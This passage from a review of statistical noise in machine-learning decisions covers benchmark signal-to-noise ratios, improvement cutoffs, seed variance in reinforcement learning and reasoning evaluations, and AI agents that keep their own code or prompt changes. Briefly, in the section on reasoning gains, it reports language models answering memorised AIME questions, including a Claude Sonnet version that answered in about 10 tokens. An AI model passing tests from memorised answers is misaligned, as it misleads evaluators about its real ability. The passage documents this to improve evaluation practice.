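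High decision accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice, because it counts a 0.1-point mistake and a 7-point mistake equally. In an extreme example from *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, a ranking that puts the worst dataset first and orders the other 24 perfectly gets only 24 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92%. A team that trained on the top-ranked dataset would lose the full 7.6 points.

### Signal and noise

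Some benchmarks are much better than others for choosing pretraining data with small models. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ranked the datasets reliably with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, did little better than guessing until the models used nearly as much compute as the target models.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to identify the useful benchmarks. They defined two quantities:

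- signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar compute
- noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints / its average score

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. A ratio of 10 means that the gap between the best and worst models' scores is ten times the typical variation in one model's score.

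Checkpoints are a convenient source of noise estimates because they require no extra training. To test whether checkpoint noise can substitute for seed noise, the team trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). This correlation is strong enough to identify the noisiest benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equal in size, so calculating a standard error still requires repeated runs.

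Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone had little correlation with it. The researchers had tried more than 20 measures of signal and kept the one that gave the strongest correlation, so the 0.79 may be inflated by a winner's curse. The inflation is probably small, since the second-best measure gave almost as strong a correlation.

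### Pass/fail scores and likelihoods

Much of the noise comes from scoring answers as right or wrong. Suppose training on one dataset raises the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer from 5% to 15%, but a wrong answer still has 30%. The model's accuracy on that question remains zero, although a likelihood measure would show the improvement.

Magnusson and colleagues used the average probability of the correct answer in small models to predict accuracy in the 1-billion-parameter models. With 0.01% of the target compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning) and the coding benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval. Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target compute, though, their ordinary accuracy tended to predict better than this probability.

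Heineman and colleagues used a related measure, bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios for models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models are used to predict their results.

| Benchmark | Ratio, pass/fail | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, pass/fail | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
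|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MBPP (code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 48% | 62% |

Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, but the last row shows that reducing noise is not always enough. BoolQ's ratio rose more than fortyfold, yet the small models' results still gave the wrong answer for over a third of pairs, because what they measured precisely did not carry over well to the larger models.

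On Minerva MATH, small models could predict which dataset would make a larger model assign more probability to correct solutions. This comparison uses the same measure at both sizes, so it does not show that small models can predict a larger model's accuracy. In DataDecide, likelihoods in small models did not help to predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on general text is also a poor guide to benchmark scores.

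Two other interventions gave smaller gains. Averaging the last few checkpoints of each small and large model raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% when the predictions came from 60-million-parameter models. Averaging smooths out fluctuations within a run but can't correct a run that went unusually well from start to finish.

The team also ranked the subjects within MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16. Decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points even though the test was much shorter. Bad questions were part of the reason for the low ratios, since half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a subset that works best on one collection of models may do so partly by luck, so a team should check it on new models before relying on it.

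### One cutoff on two benchmarks

A fixed cutoff is a different rule on each benchmark, as CommonsenseQA and MMLU illustrate. When Heineman and colleagues used 300-million-parameter models to predict larger ones, the two benchmarks had almost the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but the noise was 0.01 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU. To convert these figures to points, suppose the average score on both is 40%. Suppose also that a team keeps a new dataset if it beats the old one by at least half a point.

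| | CommonsenseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst dataset | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error of a comparison | 0.57 points | 0.23 points |
| Cutoff in standard errors | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Chance that an equally good dataset passes | 19% | 1% |
| Chance that a dataset 0.3 points better passes | 36% | 19% |
| Chance that a dataset 1 point better passes | 81% | 99% |

On CommonsenseQA, the cutoff accepts almost one in five of the datasets that are no better than the old one. On MMLU, it rejects nearly all of them, but it also rejects four out of five datasets with a real gain of 0.3 points. A significance threshold of two standard errors would require a gain of 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.45 on MMLU. These calculations include only checkpoint noise, so the real standard errors could be larger.

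The same cutoff can also become stricter as models grow. On SocialIQA, scores for open models trained with about as much compute as a 1.5-billion-parameter model differed by up to 11.9% of the average. At the compute of a 32-billion-parameter model, the range was 2.6%, while the noise had barely changed. A cutoff of 3% of the average score would be modest for the smaller models but would exceed the gap between the best and worst of the larger ones. A team would likewise be applying different standards if it used one cutoff for both a precise capability benchmark and a noisy safety benchmark.

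### The right order and the wrong size

A team choosing between two datasets only has to know which is better. If it applies an improvement cutoff, it also has to know how much better, and small runs indicate that less reliably.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight kinds of scaling law, each of which extrapolates a dataset's score from models of several sizes. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. The default version missed the actual benchmark scores by 3.1 points on average, which is more than most plausible cutoffs. Forecasts that are 3 points too high for every dataset still give the right order and gaps, but if the errors differ between datasets, a predicted one-point gain may be a poor guide to the actual gain.

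A benchmark can yield accurate forecasts but poor rankings, or the reverse. In experiments by Heineman and colleagues, a scaling law predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's SocialIQA accuracy to within 0.4%, but 150-million-parameter models ranked only 55% of dataset pairs correctly on that benchmark. On ARC Easy, the forecast was off by 5.3%, but the small models ranked 93% of pairs correctly. Cases like ARC Easy are another reason to save strict cutoffs for larger runs.

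Later training can change the order again. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine data mixtures and then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The correlation between benchmark accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun understanding, the smaller models' correlation was −0.31, although with only nine mixtures that could easily be chance.

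### How many times to repeat scarce data

Some data choices depend so strongly on model size that a precise small experiment gives the wrong answer. In October 2026, Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how often to repeat a scarce collection of 100 million tokens. The scarce text made up 80% of the training data and ordinary web text the rest, so more repetition also meant a longer run. These are the losses on unseen text from Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematics and code:

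| Model size | 4 repetitions | 8 repetitions | 16 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.021 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| 80 million | 0.898 | 0.762 | 0.866 |
| 520 million | 0.917 | 0.843 | 1.367 |

At 50 million parameters, 16 repetitions beat 8 by 0.007. A team with 16 as its baseline would have rejected 8 under any positive cutoff, and running more seeds would only have measured that difference more precisely. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions lowered the loss by 38% and needed half as many training tokens. The result held for all six seeds and for six new ones in a second experiment.

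Wang and Kanamori also fitted a curve that allows for model size. For a model with N parameters and r repetitions, it has the form

loss = A + B/√r + P·N·r

where A is a separate constant for each model size. The B term falls with repetition, because the model trains for longer. The P term rises, and it rises faster in larger models. Fitted to the models with 35 and 50 million parameters, the curve correctly picked 8 repetitions at 80 million, although the researchers made this fit after they had the 80-million results. At 520 million it picked 4, which gave a loss 0.07 higher than 8 did.

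The formula was wrong because it makes the best repetition count inversely proportional to N^(2/3), so the count falls more than threefold between 80 and 520 million parameters. Among the counts tested, the best stayed at 8. The curve had described the small models well enough to pass one test, but it assumed too steep a decline for larger ones. It still did much better than reusing the choice that worked best at 50 million parameters, which would have raised the loss by 0.52.

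In another analysis, on collections of biomedical papers and court decisions, a more flexible curve cut the error in predicting losses at untested repetition counts by more than half. But the counts it chose were slightly worse than the simpler curve's, by 0.003 on the papers and 0.010 on the court decisions. A curve can fit the measured losses better overall and still have its lowest point in slightly the wrong place.

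Keeping several candidates worked better than trusting one prediction. Wang and Kanamori extrapolated the gap between each count's loss and the best count's loss to larger models, then kept the three most promising counts. The short lists for the papers and the court decisions both included the best of the seven counts tested at 520 million parameters. Reusing the 80-million-parameter winners would have raised the loss by 0.85 on the papers and 2.49 on the court decisions. Training only the short-listed counts at the larger size would have taken about 66% less compute than training all seven, including the compute for the small runs.

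The selection formula may not fully explain the good result, because a fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 repetitions did equally well. Keeping the three repetition counts with the lowest loss at 80 million parameters did worse, since all three were too high for the larger model. A short list is more useful if it includes some options that look mediocre in small models but could do better in larger ones.

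## Reinforcement learning and reasoning results that depend on the random seed

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a reward when they work, and becomes more likely to repeat them. The model's own attempts are its training data, so a lucky discovery early in a run can change what it later learns from. As a result, two runs of the same recipe can produce very different results. Researchers saw this in simulated robots and video games years before they used reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. When they re-tested published results in these fields, many gains disappeared, although luck was not always the reason.

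### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm (TRPO) and the same settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test covered whole learning curves, where neighbouring points are correlated. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five or fewer runs.

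Some papers also reported the average of only their best few runs. If a researcher trains a model ten times and averages the best five, the result will be about 0.74 standard deviations too high, even if the new method does nothing. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included a tool for finding the best seed.

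Other differences in scores came from the implementation rather than the random seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205.

### Three runs, five runs, a hundred runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which each algorithm gets two to three hours of play per game. Most papers using the benchmark had run each algorithm three or five times. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

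The median score across games, the usual summary, varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. The DER algorithm was probably better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. The same problem appears in *CRAX* (2026), which covers eight simulated control tasks, where three runs per method were too few to rank the methods.

One of the reversals comes from a best-of-K rule. The published result for an algorithm called CURL was the maximum over several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal's team scored the older DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

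The team also warned that researchers may reject better methods early because of unlucky runs. Averaging the middle half of all scores, instead of taking the median, would save some of these methods without any more runs, because the average needs far fewer to detect the same improvement.

### A fixed cutoff with fifty runs

The most direct test of an improvement cutoff comes from ordinary supervised learning. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured noise on five tasks, including image recognition and sentiment classification. For each source of noise, they trained 200 models, varying only that source. The choice of training and test examples contributed the most variance, generally more than twice as much as the model's random starting values, which researchers commonly vary.

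They then simulated several rules for deciding whether a new algorithm beats an old one. They counted a new algorithm as meaningfully better if it would win at least 75% of single-run comparisons. One rule used a fixed cutoff of about 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result, because this was roughly the average published improvement.

| Rule | Worthless changes accepted | Meaningful improvements missed |
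|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff, one run each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Fixed cutoff, average of 50 runs each | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of contests won, with a confidence interval | about 5% | about 30% |

An algorithm that wins exactly 75% of contests has a true gain of about 0.95σ, less than half the 2σ cutoff. It passes about 23% of the time with one run of each algorithm and practically never with 50, so better measurement lowers its chance of passing, as it did for the invented laboratory's 1-point changes under a fixed cutoff. The 90% figure depends on which gains the simulation included, but a 2σ cutoff in effect requires an algorithm to win 92% of contests.

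Repeated runs are also worth less if they have something in common, such as settings that the team tuned only once. If each of k runs has variance V and the average correlation between runs is ρ, the variance of their average is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

As k grows, this approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.5, no number of runs gives a more precise estimate than two independent runs would. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting values, even 100 runs were equivalent to at most two independent ones on every task. When they also varied the data and the other random choices, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task, with no extra compute.

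### Could language experiments detect the gains they claimed?

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined papers that claimed improvements on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Most reported no significance test, so the team estimated the results of one. Only 46% of the comparisons would have had the conventional 80% power to detect the expected gain, and about 51% would have been significant.

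Test set size explains much of this. MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, has 1,725 test items. A new model would need to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, but the average claimed gain was 0.63 points. On RTE, a test of logical inference, the average claimed gain was 3.89 points, and 1.23 would have been enough for the same chance of detection.

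In one of their examples, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, and the two models agree on 90% of the questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and a significant result exaggerates the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

The 46% figure is probably too high. The team estimated the expected gains from published claims, which selection may already have inflated. They also treated each trained model as fixed, which leaves out seed noise.

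Large gains held up better. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension leaderboard, 19 of 143 submissions beat the previous best on the validation questions by enough to give a comparison on the test questions at least 80% power. Fourteen of those 19 (74%) then significantly beat the previous best on the test questions. That rate is close to what the power calculation predicted, so selection had not badly inflated the 19 gains.

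### Thirty questions

Reasoning research often relies on a far smaller test, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 questions a year. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9.1 percentage points.

This error has two parts, which Wang (2025) calls prediction noise and data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Prediction noise arises because a language model's words are sampled partly at random, so its score changes when the same test is run again. Data noise is the change that would come from using a different set of 30 questions. One small reasoning model averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between attempts. Since the total error is 9.1 points, the choice of questions must account for about √(9.1² − 6.3²), or 6.6 points.

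Suppose a team tests this model and a changed version on the same 30 questions, and keeps the change if it gains at least 5 points. If the benefit varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points, that variation adds another 2.7 points of error.

| Questions | Answers per question | Standard error of the gain | Worthless change passes | 3-point change passes | 8-point change passes |
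|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, different for each version | 1 | 12.9 | 35% | 44% | 59% |
| 30, different for each version | 16 | 9.6 | 30% | 42% | 62% |
| 30, shared | 1 | 9.3 | 30% | 42% | 63% |
| 30, shared | 16 | 3.5 | 8% | 29% | 80% |
| 300, shared | 16 | 1.1 | under 0.1% | 4% | over 99% |

When models answer each shared question only once, the cutoff mostly selects changes that scored well by chance. If 90 of every 100 candidate changes do nothing and the other ten add 3 points, the cutoff keeps about 27 that do nothing and 4 that help. The helpful changes that pass appear to add nearly 12 points rather than 3.

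Comparing models on the same questions helps a little, as does averaging several answers to each question, but combining the two methods helps much more. Wang found the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both.

When two models take the same AIME, the shared questions make the difference between their scores less noisy. An improvement cutoff benefits from this automatically, but a significance threshold benefits only if the team calculates the standard error from the difference on each question. Statisticians call this a paired comparison, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it. With 16 answers per question, a team that treats the two scores as unrelated will require a gain of about 19 points instead of 7. In the last row of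 the table, a paired threshold of two standard errors is 2.2 points and keeps about three quarters of the 3-point changes, while the 5-point cutoff keeps 4%.

Repeating a test with the same questions does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), averages of eight answers per question on AIME 2024 varied by only about 2 points between repeats. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports an interval of 13 to 16 points on either side of a score, based on 59 questions with four answers each. This interval is much wider, presumably because it also accounts for the choice of questions.

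### Reasoning gains, measured again

Many small open models gained their reputation for reasoning on AIME. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, gave nine of them the 2024 questions 20 times each and found differences of up to 15 points between attempts. (They describe this as a standard deviation, but independent answers to 30 questions cannot have one above 9.1.)

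The team then re-tested published models with the same software and type of hardware, using the best settings for each model and averaging ten attempts on AIME. The models in this table were all trained from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with further reinforcement learning. The figures are point gains over R1-Distill.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
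|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +7.3 | +4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +3.1 |

The reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15 points, but the re-test found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains across the benchmarks. That seems too harsh on FastCuRL, which did better than DeepScaleR on two of these four tests. Its gain on AIME 2025 is about 2.3 standard errors, counting only the variation between attempts. Including the variation from the choice of questions would weaken that result, but FastCuRL deserved more testing before being dismissed.

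Other gains survived easily. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on MATH500, a larger test, from 64.3% to 79.4%. OpenThinker, which learned by imitating worked solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025. The standard version of the model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

### New training seeds

Re-testing a finished model can average out the luck in its answers, but checking for a lucky training run requires training the model again, which few teams do. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of methods for assigning credit to individual steps, found repeated training runs in only 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents or mixed settings. Some more recent papers do better. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), for example, reports three training runs for several methods and, separately, three evaluation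 seeds with 32 answers per question.

*RE-0* (2026) contains an unusually clear example of a lucky training run. The researchers trained language models to write code that controls robots. On a task called "spill", the first trained model succeeded in 50 of 50 trials, compared with 34 for the untrained model. Two more models trained with new seeds succeeded in 33 trials each, no better than the untrained model. Training improved results on four other tasks with every seed. On one of these, the untrained model succeeded in 4 trials and the three trained models in 31, 44 and 36.

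*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method, Cue-GRPO, with the standard GRPO on AIME questions. The main experiment used seed 42.

| Seed | Gain in accuracy on a single attempt | Gain in questions solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The main experiment happened to show the largest gain on both measures. The gain over 256 attempts replicated, but the gain in single-attempt accuracy averaged only 0.1 points across the three seeds. A team that ran only seed 123 and judged the method by single-attempt accuracy would have dropped it.

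The random seed can also determine whether a change passes a rule against harming other abilities. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a training method improved the use of software tools by 16 points with one seed and 18 with another. The mathematics score fell by 1.5 points with the first seed, which was not significant, and by 4.0 with the second, which was. A team that rejected any change with a significant loss would have kept the method after the first run and dropped it after the second.

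To detect a true gain of δ with 80% power at the 5% level, a team needs about 16·(s/δ)² runs of each version, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. If s is 5 points, it needs about 16 runs of each version to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 100 for a 2-point gain. If s is small, a few runs are enough. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the average score over 14 benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between seeds. The new method beat the old one by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points in three pairs of runs, and the 95% interval for the average gain was 1.6 to 4.7 points.

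Those researchers paired runs that used the same seed number, but pairing did not reduce the noise. The three differences had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, while unrelated runs with the same spreads would have given about 0.47. Three pairs are too few to be conclusive, but there is no strong reason to expect pairing by seed to work as well as pairing by question, because two methods no longer learn from the same data once they start to generate different attempts.

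Fresh training seeds can also serve as a held-out test. *RLiD* (2026) chose its recipe partly from the results of seed 0, so it also reports the average of the two later seeds alone, which was 91.3%. Leaving out seed 0 requires no extra runs.

### Luck, settings, leaks and bugs

A published gain can disappear for reasons other than luck. The original Open-RS evaluation averaged 32 answers per question on AIME 2024. Based on the spread between attempts in the re-test, such an average has a standard error of about 1 point. The highest of 100 such averages would be only about 3 points too high, so lucky answers cannot explain a reported gain of 10 points or more.

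Evaluation settings could explain more of it. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran an Open-RS model on five computing clusters, its AIME score varied by up to 8 points, even after they averaged over several seeds. Another model, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Prompts and limits on answer length also affected scores. If a developer takes the baseline's score from someone else's set-up, the comparison can show a gain that comes from the difference in settings rather than from training or chance.

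A gain may also be real on one set of questions and absent on another. LIMR, a model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its starting model. On AIME 2025, it scored 7.8%, compared with 8.7% for the starting model. The AIME 2024 gain is more than six times the standard error between attempts, so more attempts at the same questions would only have confirmed it. The developers may have chosen their method or checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, which would be a winner's curse over questions, or the training may have brought out answers that the model had already memorised. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

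There is good evidence that models have memorised some questions. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of reasoning research, reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory. In *VeRA* (2026), the accuracy of 16 models fell by an average of 14.2 points on altered AIME 2024 problems and 7.1 points on altered AIME 2025 problems. Accuracy barely changed on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, so altering a problem does not by itself explain the falls. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a version of Claude Sonnet that answered two AIME 2025 questions correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few to work out the answers. On the questions in the same positions in AIME 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens.

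Some gains are real but credited to the wrong cause. The same critical review notes that training with random rewards can raise mathematics scores for Qwen models but not for Llama or OLMo models. A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen could therefore see a gain in every repetition and wrongly attribute it to that reward. A run with random rewards would reveal the mistake. A gain may also reflect better formatting instead of better reasoning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs that differed only in seed failed to answer in the requested format at rates ranging from 3% to 41%.

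An untrained control can show how much apparent improvement noise alone produces. *Phantom Gains* (2026) looked for AIME problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but did solve afterwards. The untrained control appeared to gain seven such problems, solving each one only once in its second set of 128 attempts.

Studies that change only the seed or the scoring rule, such as the retrained robot models and the Atari comparison of CURL with DER, give the clearest evidence that selection inflated a result. Most other failed replications also change the hardware, software or questions. They show that many published gains were too large, but not how much of the excess came from choosing lucky results.

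They also provide almost no evidence about wrongly dropped changes, because few people publish a method that missed a cutoff. Bouthillier and colleagues could count missed improvements only because they simulated algorithms whose true performance they knew. A laboratory could estimate how many improvements it wrongly drops by rerunning a random sample of its rejected changes with new seeds.

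## Language models that keep their own improvements

Some researchers now let a language model run the whole cycle of experiments. The model proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if the score improves at all, and then proposes another change to the result. This rule is an improvement cutoff of zero, which is the best cutoff when candidates have an average effect of zero and adopting a change has no downside of its own. In these loops most proposals are harmful, so a stricter rule makes better single decisions. But when researchers compared whole runs, the stricter rules did no better.

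### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent tries to improve the training code of a small language model. Each version of the code trains the model for five minutes, and the model is then scored in bits per byte, a measure of loss on unseen text. According to VentureBeat, the agent keeps a change if the loss falls and reverts it otherwise. However, under the agent's instructions, a gain of 0.001 that takes 20 lines of awkward code is probably not worth keeping. In one overnight run of 126 experiments, the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

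Karpathy then left the agent running for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the changes made a larger model train about 11% faster, cutting the time to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. If all 20 contributed equally, each made training about 0.6% faster, so a 1% cutoff would have rejected all of them.

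The agent did not use the larger model to choose the changes, so the 11% is much less vulnerable to the winner's curse than the loop's own scores. VentureBeat reports that all the changes carried over, but a figure for all of them together can't show that each one helped. Nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small models, has a stricter requirement for contributions. According to its documentation on Mintlify, an improvement must work in models with different numbers of layers.

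A cutoff of zero also admits changes that have no true effect, which by definition includes a new random seed. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last improvement on autoresearch's chart came from changing the seed from 42 to 137.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that worked on the same kind of task but confirmed each refinement on several seeds. The agents lowered the loss by 0.0171 in total. Halving the batch size contributed 0.0090, and some later changes contributed only about 0.0005 each.

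OpenAI used a much stricter rule for a contest to train small models in ten minutes. The contest rules on Mintlify require a new record to beat the old one by about 0.0072 bits per byte, with a p-value below 0.01. If the AutoScientists team had required the same minimum gain from each change, only the new batch size would have passed, and 47% of the total improvement would have been discarded. A contestant could keep the smaller changes by submitting them together, because their combined effect lowered the loss by 0.0080.

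People have also made a lot of progress through small gains. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, an average of about 4% per record. METR warns that failed attempts don't appear in the history, and that gains in a model of 124 million parameters may not transfer to much larger ones.

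Testing one change at a time has another drawback, which *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) calls greedy hill-climbing. The agent can only move to a version that scores better immediately, so it rejects a component that needs a different learning rate unless the agent happens to change both at once.

### Errors that candidates share

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) is the fullest study of such loops. In its experiments, a language model rewrites the instruction that guides its answers. In each round it writes K new versions, usually four, and scores them on the same n questions as the current version, or incumbent. Greedy acceptance keeps the highest-scoring new version if it scores higher than the incumbent.

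Hu and Tang split the noise into two parts:

measured gain = δ + c + η

Here δ is a candidate's true effect, c is an error that all candidates in a round share, and η is an error specific to that candidate. Candidates share an error because each one's gain is its score minus the same incumbent's score. If the incumbent scored high by luck on these questions, all the candidates look worse by the same amount.

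Suppose the true effects in a round have a standard deviation of s and the individual errors have a standard deviation of e. On fresh questions, the best-scoring candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The shared error is missing from the formula because it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and on fresh questions it averages zero.

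With 16 questions, s might be 7 points and e might be 6. The best of four candidates would then look 4 points better than it is, and the best of sixteen would look 7 points better. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.5 points, and the best of four would look 0.3 points better than it is.

This formula describes the best candidate before it is compared with the incumbent. Keeping the candidate only if it beats the incumbent adds more inflation when most candidates are harmful, because a harmful candidate can pass only by luck.

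### Most later proposals are harmful

Hu and Tang ran loops in which they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions to measure how good the proposals were. They used small Qwen models and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question."

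The first rewrite often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of first-round candidates beat the original instruction. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of candidates improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average candidate lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger models' later candidates were about as bad as those from weaker models.

With 16 questions, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The formula's predictions of this percentage were off by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 3 when Hu and Tang replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects, which included a few disastrous rewrites.

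Proposals also get worse over time in loops that edit machine learning code. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) found that in a set of public logs, 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. A language model judged proposals before the agent ran them, and the accuracy of its firm verdicts fell from 82.8% to 56.9% as successful changes accumulated. Giving the model a record of similar past attempts and their outcomes raised its later accuracy to 83.5%.

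### What the loops reported and what they gained

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, with hypotheses they wrote down in advance. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each rule and number of questions. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance. The gap is the final instruction's score on the selection questions minus its held-out accuracy, and all figures are in percentage points.

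| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Gap, 16 questions | Gap, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC. The difference on GSM8K was too small to distinguish from noise, and the loops gained nothing on Banking77 with either set.

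Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that started from a good instruction, had the same problem. With 16 questions, its loops reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its held-out accuracy fell 1.5 points on TREC and rose 0.2 on Banking77.

Adding validation questions helps less when it leaves fewer evaluations for trying new instructions. GEPA is a program that evolves instructions and picks the one with the best score on a validation set. With a fixed number of evaluations on TREC, it collected 91 candidates when it used 16 validation questions and 9 when it used 256. The held-out gains were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, although the gain measured on the 16 validation questions was 45 points. In MIPROv2, another such program, the pool of proposed instructions was nearly the same for both set sizes. The larger set raised the gain on TREC from 5.8 points to 11.4,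 but used 16 times as many evaluations.

### How a lucky incumbent creates a hidden cutoff

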